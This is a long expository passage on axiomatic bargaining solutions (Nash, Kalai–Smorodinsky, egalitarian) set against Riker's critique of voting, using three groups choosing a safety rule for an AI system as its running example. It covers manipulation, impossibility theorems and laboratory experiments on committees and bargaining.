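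The argument uses a larger, imaginary feasible set that contains every outcome whose utilities total at most 3, down to some common floor. This set looks the same from each group's position, so symmetry requires equal utilities and efficiency requires a total of 3, which gives (1, 1, 1). The actual feasible set lies inside the imaginary one and contains (1, 1, 1), so by independence of unchosen options its solution is also (1, 1, 1), which is the 68–32 lottery.

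Without lotteries, the step about mixing fails, and the theorem doesn't apply. One can still multiply the gains from three fixed rules, as above, but the axioms no longer single out the result in the same way. *Proportional Nash solutions* notes that the formula typically gives several winners on such menus, and the paper narrows them down with an idea from the main rival solution.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

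Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed that rival in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, objecting to independence of unchosen options. Suppose two parties can have utilities of (7.5, 7.5), or either can have 10 while the other gets nothing, or they can choose any lottery among these. The Nash solution is (7.5, 7.5). If (10, 7) also becomes available, neither party's best possible outcome changes, and at every level of party 1's utility, party 2 can get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), so party 2 ends up worse off even though the opportunities have improved.

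Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the feasible set grows and the other parties' largest possible gains stay the same, the remaining party must not end up worse off. Together with Nash's other three axioms, this again leaves one solution for two parties, the efficient outcome at which each gets the same share of its largest possible gain. In the small example, both parties now get about 7.7. The drawback is that removing an option nobody chose can change the result by lowering a party's largest possible gain.

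For three or more parties, exactly equal shares may require throwing some utility away. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, therefore modified the solution to raise the smallest share as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Among the three rules, the largest possible gains for groups 1, 2 and 3 are 20, 12 and 8. The smallest share is 5/12, or about 0.42, under A (group 2), 0.50 under B (groups 1 and 3) and 0.30 under C (group 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is therefore B.

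The egalitarian solution, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives all parties the same absolute gain and makes that gain as large as possible. When no option gives equal gains, it selects the one whose smallest gain is largest. The smallest gains are 5 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so it selects C. The solution is strongly monotonic, meaning that no party ever loses when the feasible set grows, but it is not independent of scale. Halving all of group 1's utilities leaves the group's preferences unchanged, but C's smallest gain falls to 3 while A's stays at 5, so the egalitarian solution changes to A. The other two solutions stay the same. Anyone who uses the egalitarian solution therefore has to claim that a unit of utility means the same for every group.

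When the groups can use lotteries, they can equalise shares or gains exactly. The table gives the probability of each rule under each solution and the resulting expected utilities.

| Solution | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 68% | 32% | 0% | 16.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 44% | 40% | 16% | 13.8 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Egalitarian | 12% | 1% | 87% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

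So three reputable formulas applied to the same numbers give three different answers, with or without lotteries. Riker made the same kind of complaint about the spacecraft trajectories. Anyone can inspect why the bargaining formulas disagree, since each follows from an explicit list of axioms. But this doesn't give bargaining an advantage over voting, because voting methods can also be derived from axioms, as Maskin did for the Borda count.

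### How the formulas avoid Arrow's theorem

Bargaining formulas use strengths of preference and a disagreement point as well as the rankings that Arrow's theorem is about. Sen showed that strengths of preference alone are not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result without a way to compare different people's utilities. The egalitarian solution makes that comparison explicitly, while the Nash solution uses the disagreement point to avoid needing it.

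Moving from B to A doubles group 1's gain, cuts group 2's to five twelfths and multiplies group 3's by one and a half. The product of these ratios is 1.25, so A is better. The ratios don't depend on the units that the groups use, but they do depend on the zero, which is the value of no agreement. Adding 100 to all of group 1's utilities changes nothing about its preferences, but if we then multiplied the utilities without first subtracting that value, C would beat A by 6,784 to 3,600. So we need to know how group 1 values no agreement to say by what factor its gain has changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the same zero and takes each party's best feasible outcome as a second reference point.

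Arrow's independence condition, restated for utilities, requires society's ranking of A and B to depend only on how people value A and B. The Nash product violates this condition because its ranking also depends on how people value having no agreement. A follower of Riker who dismisses the Borda ranking because it violates independence therefore needs some further reason to accept the Nash product.

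Nash's fourth axiom concerns changes in the available options while people's opinions stay the same, as in Arrow's story about the candidate who dies after the poll. It differs from the Arrow condition that often shares its name. The Nash solution satisfies the axiom, so the groups would still get the 68–32 lottery if they struck C from the list.

The product of gains used in bargaining can also serve as a statement of what society prefers. A defender of bargaining might say that a bargaining solution does not need Arrow's condition because it only divides the gains from cooperation and does not claim to report a social preference. However, *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) uses such a product to rank all social states. It assumes an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everybody, measures people's gains from there, and shows that the resulting function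 meets several criteria for a rational social ranking. If no agreement serves as the origin in the running example, society ranks A first, B second and C third, and there is no cycle. Anyone who accepts strengths of preference and a common zero as legitimate inputs, including a populist, can call this ranking the popular will.

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that this ranking can let a minute change for someone who is very badly off outweigh enormous changes for others. If one person's gain rises from 0.01 to 1 while the gains of six others fall from 1,000 to 500 each, the product of all seven gains still goes up.

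### Why rankings alone cannot settle a bargain

Shapley argued in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, published in a conference volume in 1969) that a theory of bargaining needs strengths of preference, despite the trouble they cause, and cannot rely on rankings alone. With two parties and a continuous range of possible agreements, the only solutions that depend on rankings alone give one party everything or leave the parties with no agreement.

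Kıbrıs uses an example to show why a method based only on rankings cannot split a good between two parties. Suppose they share one unit and each party's utility equals its portion, so their utilities add up to 1. Changing the first party's utility to its square root, and the second party's utility *u* to 1 − √(1 − *u*), preserves both parties' orders of preference, so the method must select the same agreement as before. The new utilities also add up to 1, so the set of feasible utilities is unchanged, and the method must select the same pair of utilities as before. But the agreement with utilities (0.25, 0.75) now has utilities (0.5, 0.5), so a method that selected it cannot meet both requirements. The same problem rules out every division except those that give one party everything. The only other outcome whose utilities stay the same is no agreement.

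The impossibility holds only for two parties. Shapley himself appears to have found a solution for three that uses only rankings, and later work extended it to larger numbers. Many ranking-only methods also exist when the number of options is finite, as with A, B and C. They are of little use to the three groups, though, because each rule is ranked first by one group, second by another and third by the remaining one. A method that uses only these rankings and favours no group or rule can only declare a tie or draw lots with equal chances.

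Some measure of intensity is therefore necessary, but the one in Nash's theory also depends on attitudes to risk. In another of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, and both prefer membership at any tariff to no deal. If both are neutral towards risk, the Nash solution puts the tariff halfway between the lowest and highest possible rates. If the candidate is more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff rate, the Nash solution drops to a third of the maximum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.38 of it. The candidate still wants a high tariff, but it gets a lower one because it is more afraid of ending up with no deal. That is plausible as a description of hard bargaining, but it is difficult to see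 why a fair procedure should penalise caution.

### What the axioms do and do not establish

Nash's theorem proves that, for given utilities and a given disagreement point, only one outcome satisfies the four axioms. It doesn't justify the axioms. How much this matters depends on what the solution is for. Nash meant it to describe what two rational people should expect from bargaining. He said his symmetry axiom expresses "equality of bargaining skill", which is an assumption about the negotiators and has no obvious connection with justice.

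The Nash solution has support from outside the axioms as a description of bargaining. Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and delay leaves both worse off. In 1986, Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that the outcome of this game approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. This result describes what patient, rational negotiators would do. A designer who wants to impose the solution on people who have not negotiated needs an argument that the result is fair, and Kıbrıs notes that different applications may call for different axioms.

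Without the symmetry axiom, the other three axioms allow a family of weighted Nash solutions, in which each party's gain is raised to a power that represents its bargaining strength. Among the three rules, A wins under equal weights. If group 2 has twice the weight of the others, B wins with a weighted product of 5,760, against 3,072 for C and 3,000 for A. If group 3 has three times the weight of the others, C wins. People therefore have to decide who counts as a party and how much weight each party gets before the formula can select a rule. A referendum raises the same problem, but the convention of one person, one vote is a familiar solution.

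All these solutions also depend only on the utilities of the possible agreements. If group 1 gains 20 from rule A, the formulas give the same result whether it gains because the rule shifts the cost of accidents onto other people or because the rule spares it pointless paperwork. Critics such as the economist John Roemer have objected to this feature, which theorists call welfarism.

Ordinary people's judgements might lend the formula some authority. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked online participants to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equal groups. One proposal, for example, cut the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the others, while another cut it by 51 dollars for everyone. The first has the larger sum of savings and the second the larger product. Over many scenarios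 in which sum and product disagreed, participants strongly preferred the option with the larger product. This is some evidence that multiplying utilities matches common intuitions better than adding them. It is weaker evidence for the Nash solution over its rivals, because in a case like this one the egalitarian solution also picks the equal split. Participants also had no stake in the result, since they were judging proposals for other people.

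The three groups have a stake in which bargaining formula is used. If they must adopt one rule outright, the Nash solution selects group 1's favourite, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects group 2's and the egalitarian solution selects group 3's. The groups would then disagree about the axioms instead of the rules, and a majority vote among the formulas would cycle as the vote among the rules did. If they can adopt lotteries over the rules, the vote doesn't cycle. Groups 2 and 3 prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery to the Nash lottery, and groups 1 and 2 prefer it to the egalitarian lottery, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would win a majority vote.

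## Whether cycling, agenda control and strategic voting have counterparts in bargaining

With A, B and C as the only options, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions select A, B and C respectively, so Riker's complaint that the result depends on the method applies to bargaining formulas as much as to voting rules. He also complained that whoever sets the agenda can steer the result, that voters can hide what they want, and that majority preferences can cycle. Bargaining has no order of motions to control, but someone must specify what happens if the talks fail, which options are available and how much each party likes them, and changing any of these can change the outcome.

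### Steering through the disagreement point

In the example so far, the AI system stays switched off if the groups adopt no rule, and this outcome is worth 0 to each of them. Suppose instead that group 2 already holds a licence for a small system, which is worth 4 to it and which it would keep if the talks failed. The groups value A, B and C as before, but group 2's gains from the three rules fall from 5, 12 and 8 to 1, 8 and 4. The products of the groups' gains become 120 for A, 320 for B and 192 for C, so the Nash solution moves from A to B, group 2's favourite.

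If an existing law would also compensate group 3 for accidents, and the group values that compensation at 3, the products become 60, 80 and 120, so the Nash solution is C, group 3's favourite. The table shows what each formula selects in the three cases.

| Value of no agreement to groups 1, 2 and 3 | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | A | B | C |
| (0, 4, 0) | B | B | B and C tie |
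| (0, 4, 3) | C | C | C |

A mediator who decides what counts as "no agreement" can therefore get any of the three rules out of the Nash formula. In the last row all the formulas agree, so here the disagreement point matters at least as much as the choice of axioms. The mediator could not steer a majority vote among A, B and C in this way, because every group still ranks no agreement last and the result would not change.

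The parties can also influence the outcome themselves by making threats. Suppose the groups start from the last row, where the result is C, and group 1 can credibly threaten to have the licence revoked and the compensation law repealed if the talks fail. The disagreement point returns to (0, 0, 0), and the Nash solution moves to A. Group 1's utility rises from 6 to 20, and it never has to carry out the threat.

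It is hard to find a neutral disagreement point that would prevent this. Giving each party what it could secure if all the others worked against it favours the parties with the most power to hurt others, and using the status quo favours those who have done well out of the past.

### Steering through the menu

Suppose group 3 proposes a fourth rule, D, which gives it a gain of 40 and each other group a gain of 1. None of the three formulas selects D, but its presence raises group 3's largest possible gain from 8 to 40. Group 3's gain of 4 under B is now a tenth of that maximum instead of a half. The smallest share that any group gets of its largest possible gain is now 0.15 under A, 0.10 under B, 0.20 under C and 0.05 under D. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore moves from B to C, group 3's favourite of the original three rules.

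This trick does not work on the other two formulas. Given a disagreement point, the Nash solution scores each rule by the product of the parties' gains and the egalitarian solution scores it by the smallest gain, and neither score depends on which other rules are under consideration. This is an advantage over voting rules such as plurality, where adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change the winner.

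The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a worse problem when the groups consider only two rules at a time. Between A and B, the smallest shares are 0.42 under A and 0.50 under B, so it selects B. Between B and C they are 0.50 and 0.60, so it selects C. Between A and C they are 0.63 and 0.30, so it selects A. These choices form a cycle in the opposite direction to the majority cycle. If the groups applied the solution to one pair and then compared the winner with the remaining rule, the last rule to enter would always win, as in the majority votes.

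Bargainers don't have to apply the formula to the rules in pairs, and it selects B when they apply it to all three at once. But a committee doesn't have to vote on the rules in pairs either, and Riker's complaint was that someone chooses the procedure.

### Settling in stages

Negotiators often settle one matter and then move on to the next, with the first agreement as the new fallback. If they were choosing among the three rules, they would not move past their first agreement, because each rule is some group's favourite and that group would refuse to give it up. Bargaining in stages matters more when the parties can divide something into small shares.

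Suppose only groups 1 and 2 negotiate. In a first round they can reach any pair of gains that adds up to at most 10. Adding a second issue lets them reach any pair in which group 1's gain plus twice group 2's gain is at most 24. If they negotiate everything at once, the Nash solution gives group 1 a gain of 12 and group 2 a gain of 6. If they settle the first round separately, they agree on 5 each. With (5, 5) as the new disagreement point, the second round adds 4.5 for group 1 and 2.25 for group 2, for totals of 9.5 and 7.25. Group 2 therefore wants to negotiate in stages and group 1 does not, so the person who schedules the talks can favour either of them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same figures here.

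Kalai ruled this out with a condition he called step-by-step negotiation. The solution to a larger problem must be the same whether the parties start from the original disagreement point or from the solution to a smaller problem contained in the larger one. The egalitarian solution meets this condition. In the example, it gives each group 5 in the first round and 3 in the second, the same total of 8 that each would get if they negotiated everything at once. Kalai used the condition to single out the proportional solutions, which keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. In the egalitarian solution, that ratio is one to one.

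Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, explains why this might matter to negotiators. Suppose the parties know that some options are available but must wait to learn about others. They would like an interim deal that protects them if talks break down before then. But if the interim deal changes the final one, they will fight over it or refuse to sign it. In the example, group 1 would reject an interim deal of 5 each under the Nash solution, because the group would end up with 2.5 less. Rachmilevitch proves that, under a few mild conditions, only the proportional solutions always allow an interim deal that doesn't affect the final outcome.

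The egalitarian solution has this immunity, but it requires comparing one group's utility with another's, which is as contestable as anything in the theory of voting.

Two other ways of limiting the scheduler's power avoid that comparison. The simpler one is to agree that nothing takes effect until the parties have settled every issue, so the original disagreement point stays in force. In the example, group 2 could no longer use the 5 from the first round as a fallback in the second. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (1997) compares sequential talks under such a rule with talks that cover all the issues together.

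The other way is to cut the negotiation into ever smaller steps, with each agreement serving as the fallback for the next. O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, show that in the limit the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lead to the same path of agreements. That path depends only on how each party ranks the outcomes. This holds even with two parties, where Shapley had shown that no sensible one-off solution can rely on rankings alone. Fine steps therefore remove the need to choose between the two solutions or to measure intensity of preference, but they make the result depend on the agenda, the order in which new possibilities come up for negotiation. O'Neill and colleagues take that order as given. They mention other work that treats the choice of agenda as a separate bargaining problem, but the same difficulty then arises in bargaining over the agenda.

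### False reports

A formula requires information about how much each party values each option, and only the parties can provide it. The table gives one profitable lie for each formula, assuming that the other groups report honestly and that failing to agree is worth 0.

| Formula | Honest result | False report | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | A | Group 2 values A at 3 instead of 5 | B, group 2's favourite |
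| Kalai–Smorodinsky | B | Group 1 values B at 8 instead of 10 | A, group 1's favourite |
| Egalitarian | C | Group 1 values C at 4 instead of 6 | A, group 1's favourite |

All three lies are small and leave each group's ranking of the rules unchanged, which makes them harder to detect than strategic votes. When group 1 votes for B over A, anyone who knows from its speeches or past conduct that it prefers A can tell the vote is insincere. But group 2's false number is consistent with everything it has said and done about the three rules. To expose it, someone would have to offer group 2 a real choice between A for certain and, say, a one-in-three chance of B and otherwise no agreement. Its true utilities imply that it would choose A, but its reported utilities imply that it would choose the gamble.

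Misreporting can backfire in bargaining, as it can in voting. Suppose group 3 tries to get its favourite, C, under the Nash solution by lowering its figure for A from 6 to 4.5. A's product falls to 450, below B's 480, so the groups adopt B, group 3's worst rule. To get C, group 3 would have had to lower its figure for B too.

If every group exaggerates, the formula loses the information that distinguishes it from a vote, which is how strongly each group prefers one rule to another. Suppose each of three groups claims to value its favourite rule at 100, its second choice at 10 and its last choice at 1. If each rule is one group's favourite, another's second choice and the third's last choice, the claimed values for every rule multiply to 1,000, and the Nash solution is a tie.

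In some settings, universal lying does less damage. Kıbrıs models the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country as a game in which each side chooses whether to present itself as cautious or neutral towards risk. The Nash solution gives a worse deal to a side that appears cautious, so each side does better by claiming neutrality, whatever the other claims. Both therefore claim it, and the tariff is half the maximum however cautious they really are.

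*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows that under the Nash solution, each of two parties does best to present itself as the least cautious person who could share its ranking of the outcomes. If they are dividing a single good, they split it equally. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extends the analysis to several goods. With a technical restriction on what people can buy, any allocation that a market would produce if both people began with the same income and traded according to their true tastes can also result from bargaining in which both lie as well as they can. This holds under the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and others like them.

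This is somewhat reassuring for a defender of bargaining, because manipulation does not produce arbitrary results in these cases, and which formula the parties use may not matter much. However, these theorems are about dividing goods between two people. The tie at 1,000 shows that the outcome need not be so orderly when three groups choose among a few indivisible rules.

### Whether any honest procedure exists

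It is almost impossible to design a formula that uses strengths of preference and never gives anyone a reason to lie. Aanund Hylland proved this in an unpublished 1980 paper, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. The result covers procedures that take every person's utilities for three or more options and return a lottery over the options. If such a procedure always adopts an option that everyone ranks first, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, then it is a random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite option of one person drawn at random, with each person's chance of being drawn fixed in advance.

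The proof begins with two voters. Suppose voter 1 ranks x first, while voter 2 ranks y first and considers x almost as good. Voter 2 could always claim to rank x first and would then get x for certain, so an honest report must leave voter 2 nearly as well off. Almost all the probability must therefore go to x and y. The split between them cannot depend on voter 1's opinions of the other options, because voter 1 would then report whatever opinions gave x the larger chance. Dutta and colleagues then show that the split is the same for every pair of options, so each voter has a fixed chance of prevailing.

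The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both choose an option that is everyone's favourite when there is one, and neither is a random dictatorship, so under each somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Bargaining formulas ask people for more information than a ranking, but they can still be manipulated, like the voting methods covered by Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem.

Procedures that never reward lying also have a serious drawback. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each have a different favourite but all agree on the same second choice. Random dictatorship, one such procedure, gives that obvious compromise no chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that if such a procedure uses only rankings and must produce a lottery that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else, a single person has to dictate the result.

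Weakening the demand for honesty gives a more hopeful result. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, study a procedure in which voters can replace a random dictatorship with a compromise if they all agree. This is a small bargain with a lottery as its disagreement point. Whatever the voters believe about one another, the procedure has an equilibrium in which everyone expects to do at least as well as under the lottery. But people decide whether to accept the compromise before they know what the others want, and some may learn afterwards that they would have done better under the lottery. Börgers and Smith prove that every procedure other than random dictatorship sometimes leaves someone worse off than the lottery would have, once everyone's preferences are known.

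### Deals that never happen

Voting usually produces some decision, even a bad one, but under unanimity a party that overstates its reluctance can end up with no agreement. If group 2 claims that A is worse for it than no agreement, A is ruled out and the Nash solution is B. If group 1 also makes this claim about B and C, and group 3 makes it about A and B, no rule is left and the system stays switched off. Every group then gets 0, although any of the three rules would have given each at least 4.

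The best-known theorem about such failures is by the economist Roger Myerson and the same Satterthwaite who studied strategic voting. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller with one object and a possible buyer. Each knows privately what the object is worth to them and has only a probability estimate of what it is worth to the other, and it is uncertain which of them values it more. They prove that no procedure can meet three requirements at once without an outside subsidy:

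- Each side does best to be honest if the other is honest.
- Neither side ever expects to lose by taking part.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

In their example, both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller names two thirds of their valuation plus 1/4, and the buyer names two thirds of theirs plus 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52, a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they don't trade, although trading would have created a gain of 0.2. Trade happens only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no voluntary bargaining game without a subsidy achieves higher expected gains.

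About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail under this rule, but they are the least valuable ones, so only about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost. Whether that is a small loss depends on what the parties are negotiating about. A missed sale is a minor matter, but having no rule for an AI system already in use might not be.

The theorem has limits. If the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3, they can agree in advance to trade at a price of 2 if both are willing, and no worthwhile trade fails. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* points out that the proof assumes money simply adds to the value of the object, and finds natural examples without this assumption in which efficient trade is possible. The theorem also concerns a single object sold for money. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*,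 notes that labour contracts and international agreements cover several connected issues, although payments are central to most such negotiations. Groups that disagree about a safety rule may have no acceptable way to pay one another.

The second requirement matters most for the comparison with voting. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures that lead people to report their preferences honestly and need no subsidy, but under them a person who knows their own preferences may expect to lose by taking part. The failed trades therefore result from letting people refuse, which is what made bargaining attractive to someone who shares Riker's worries.

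### Majorities that can redivide

The right to refuse also prevents cycles in bargaining. Without it, any two of the three groups could impose a division of 12 units of money on the third. Say they start with an equal split of (4, 4, 4), and groups 1 and 2 impose (6, 6, 0). Group 3 then offers group 2 a better deal, and they impose (0, 8, 4). Groups 1 and 3 replace this with (3, 0, 9), and groups 1 and 2 then restore (4, 4, 4). Each step makes both members of the new majority better off.

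Any division can be overturned this way, because at least one group has something, and the other two can take it and share it. Game theorists say that the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition would use its power to replace, is empty. Negotiating doesn't prevent cycles by itself, since the groups in this example negotiate throughout. In bargaining theory, cycles cannot arise because only the coalition of everyone can impose an outcome.

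With that change, every division that uses up the money is in the core, because nobody can gain without someone else losing and refusing. Rules A, B and C are in the core too. Each of them loses to another under majority rule, but under unanimity neither of the others can replace the one that the groups adopt first.

Adopting a rule therefore has lasting consequences. Suppose rule A is in force and will stay in force if the talks fail. The disagreement point is then (20, 5, 6). Groups 2 and 3 both prefer C, but group 1 would lose 14 by moving to it and will refuse. Under every formula, A stays in place, as B or C would if it had been adopted first. A veto can also block every rule. If group 3 valued having the system switched off at 9, which is more than any rule gives it, the system would stay off, although both other groups would gain from any of the rules.

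A Rikerian might accept this bias towards rules already in force, because the restraints Riker favoured, such as a second legislative chamber and constitutional limits, also make it harder to change the law. But the bias makes the outcome depend on history, and a different history could have produced a different rule with an equally good claim to fairness. Riker called the results of votes arbitrary in this sense.

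### How far the charges are equal

Bargaining is more stable than majority rule. Once the utilities, the menu and the disagreement point are fixed, a bargaining formula gives an answer, or at worst a tie, while majority comparison may give no stable answer even when everyone's preferences are known. The Borda count, another voting method, also avoids cycles, but it ties all three rules, and the Nash solution breaks that tie by using strengths of preference.

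The guarantee that no party ends up below the disagreement point is more valuable. A group that reports honestly can never get an outcome it values less than no agreement, whatever the others report. Majority rule offers no such protection, because two groups can always outvote the third, and the chain of votes described earlier took three groups from a moderate rule to one that all of them liked less. The guarantee is only as good as the disagreement point, though, so a group with a poor fallback can receive very little even when the formula is applied correctly. The guarantee also doesn't protect people who are not parties to the bargain.

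Bargaining and voting seem about equally vulnerable to agenda control. The Nash and egalitarian solutions resist tampering with the set of options better than most voting methods do, but all three bargaining solutions depend on a disagreement point that someone has to specify, and majority voting on the same options does not.

Strategic behaviour seems to me to count more heavily against bargaining than against voting. A strategic voter usually has to know roughly how others will vote, and in a large electorate one false ballot seldom changes the result. A party to a three-sided negotiation can always affect the result, and in the cases Crawford and Varian studied, a party can gain by lying without knowing anything about the other side.

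Riker argued against the weaker form of populism that nobody can tell whether honest votes would have produced the same winner. If that disqualifies a referendum, it also disqualifies a bargaining formula that relies on the parties' own reports of how strongly they feel, which are harder to check than their rankings. If the parties negotiate directly instead, no arbitrator needs to know their utilities, and the agreement rests on their consent alone. But private information can still prevent agreements that would benefit everyone, and the terms will depend on who would lose least by walking away.

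## Laboratory experiments on committee voting and on bargaining

Riker held that observers of a real vote usually cannot tell whether people voted sincerely, because nobody can see what they want. Experimenters get around this by paying participants according to the outcome. If a participant earns 20 dollars when a committee adopts A and 10 dollars when it adopts B, the experimenter can be fairly confident that she prefers A. The experimenter can then compare the committee's decision with what a theory predicts for people with those preferences. The same technique works for negotiations.

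### Committees with and without an unbeaten point

Charles Plott's 1967 theorem shows how rarely a space of options contains a point that no majority would replace. He and the political scientist Morris Fiorina later tested what committees do with and without such a point. Each five-member committee chose a point on a two-dimensional board, and each member had a private chart of what he would earn at every point. Members proposed changes and voted on them by majority until a majority wanted to stop.

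Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, compared the decisions of experimental committees with the predictions of models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When a committee had an unbeaten point, that point was consistently the best predictor of the decision. McKelvey proved that without such a point, a chain of majority votes can lead almost anywhere, but the decisions of committees without one scattered less than such theories suggested. Committees playing for large payments behaved quite differently from those playing for much smaller ones, and Fiorina and Plott concluded that experiments with poorly motivated participants may reveal little about politics.

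Other committee experiments of the 1970s also found that the unbeaten point is a very good predictor. But Plott and Rogerson (1979) point out that nobody had adequately explained how committees reach it.

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), Jan Sauermann retested both of Fiorina and Plott's findings, using two of their sets of preferences but having each committee make many decisions in a row instead of one. Committees that had an unbeaten point drifted away from it as the experiment went on. Having such a point made no noticeable difference to how stable a committee's decisions were.

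This is a problem for Riker, because the committees that should have wandered did not, and for anyone who would treat a stable result as the popular will. If committees settle down with or without an unbeaten point, and move away from one when they have it, then something other than the pattern of majority preferences is helping to keep their decisions stable. One possible explanation is that members want to share the earnings fairly over time.

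### Steering a group through its agenda

In *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), Michael Levine and Plott describe how they shaped the agenda for a vote in their large flying club. The club had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Levine and Plott designed an agenda that would lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club voted for that fleet.

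Plott and Levine then tried the idea on laboratory groups whose payoffs they controlled. They concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that, within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems enough to control a group's decision. They said they did not yet know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the effect.

A club cannot vote on every pair of a few hundred fleets, so the agenda for such a decision is usually a series of questions that each remove some of the options. The three groups choosing among rules A, B and C could likewise vote first on whether to adopt one rule and, if they reject it, choose between the other two. The result depends on which rule comes first and on how the groups decide their votes. The table compares groups that vote for whichever side contains their favourite with groups that anticipate the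 result of the second vote.

| First question | Result if groups follow their favourite | Result if groups look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt A, or one of the others? | B | A |
| Adopt B, or one of the others? | C | B |
| Adopt C, or one of the others? | A | C |

In the first row, groups 2 and 3 reject A because their favourites are among the other rules. B then beats C, and group 3 ends up with its worst rule. If group 3 had looked ahead, it would have voted for A. The setter can get any of the three rules whether or not voters look ahead, but needs to know which they will do, because the agenda that produces A when they look ahead produces B when they don't.

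Experimenters have therefore studied whether people vote strategically. Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt reported in 1989 that laboratory committees with a fixed agenda voted sincerely at first, and that strategic voting appeared only after members had met repeatedly to make the same decision. Some people need less practice. Plott's *Transcript of a Five-Member Committee Experiment* (2014) describes its participants, second-year law students, as articulate, sensitive to moral concerns and skilled in strategic behaviour. An agenda setter probably has the best chance with a group that meets once to settle an unfamiliar question, as the flying club did.

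### Dividing a dollar

The best-known early test of Nash's axioms is *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974). Nydegger and Owen recruited 60 male undergraduates, paid each a dollar to attend, and had them bargain face to face in pairs over how to divide more money. A pair that failed to agree got nothing further. Ten pairs bargained under each of three sets of terms. The table lists player I's amount first, and its predictions treat cents as utilities.

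| Terms | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $1 | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| Divide $1, but player I may get at most 60¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 37.5¢, 62.5¢ | 50¢, 50¢ | 50¢, 50¢ |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2¢ each to player I and 1¢ each to player II | 60¢, 30¢ | 60¢, 30¢ | 40¢, 40¢ | 40¢, 40¢ |

The cap made no difference, which supports Nash's axiom about unchosen options against the rival axiom of Kalai and Smorodinsky. The result with the chips counted against the axiom that both theories share, independence of the scale of utility. Under that axiom, making a chip worth twice as much to one player should not change how the players divide the chips, but every pair gave player I 20 chips and player II 40. Each pair earned 10 cents less in total than it would have from an equal split of the chips. Nydegger and Owen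 explain the division by saying that people compare their gains whenever they can, although Nash's theory treats such comparisons as meaningless.

Critics could reply that cents don't measure utility, since a cautious player and a bold one may value the same 40 cents differently. Nash's theory yields no prediction until someone measures those differences.

### What bargainers know about each other

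Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf found a way around this in 1979. In their games, pairs divided 100 lottery tickets, and a player with 40 tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal cash prize. Nash's utilities come from preferences among lotteries, so anyone who prefers the prize to nothing has a utility that rises in proportion to the number of tickets, however cautious they are. The size of the prize affects only the unit of measurement. The Nash solution is therefore 50 tickets each, even if one player's prize is three times the other's.

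Roth and Malouf (1982) summarise the results in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. The 38 participants sat at separate terminals and exchanged typed messages with anonymous opponents. Each played four games, one of which had prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and the player with the smaller prize got on average 2.5 fewer tickets than the other, which is close to the Nash solution. In the other eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes, and the player with the smaller prize got on average about 35 more tickets. Equal expected winnings would have required a difference of 50, so on average these pairs ended up about two thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal expected winnings.

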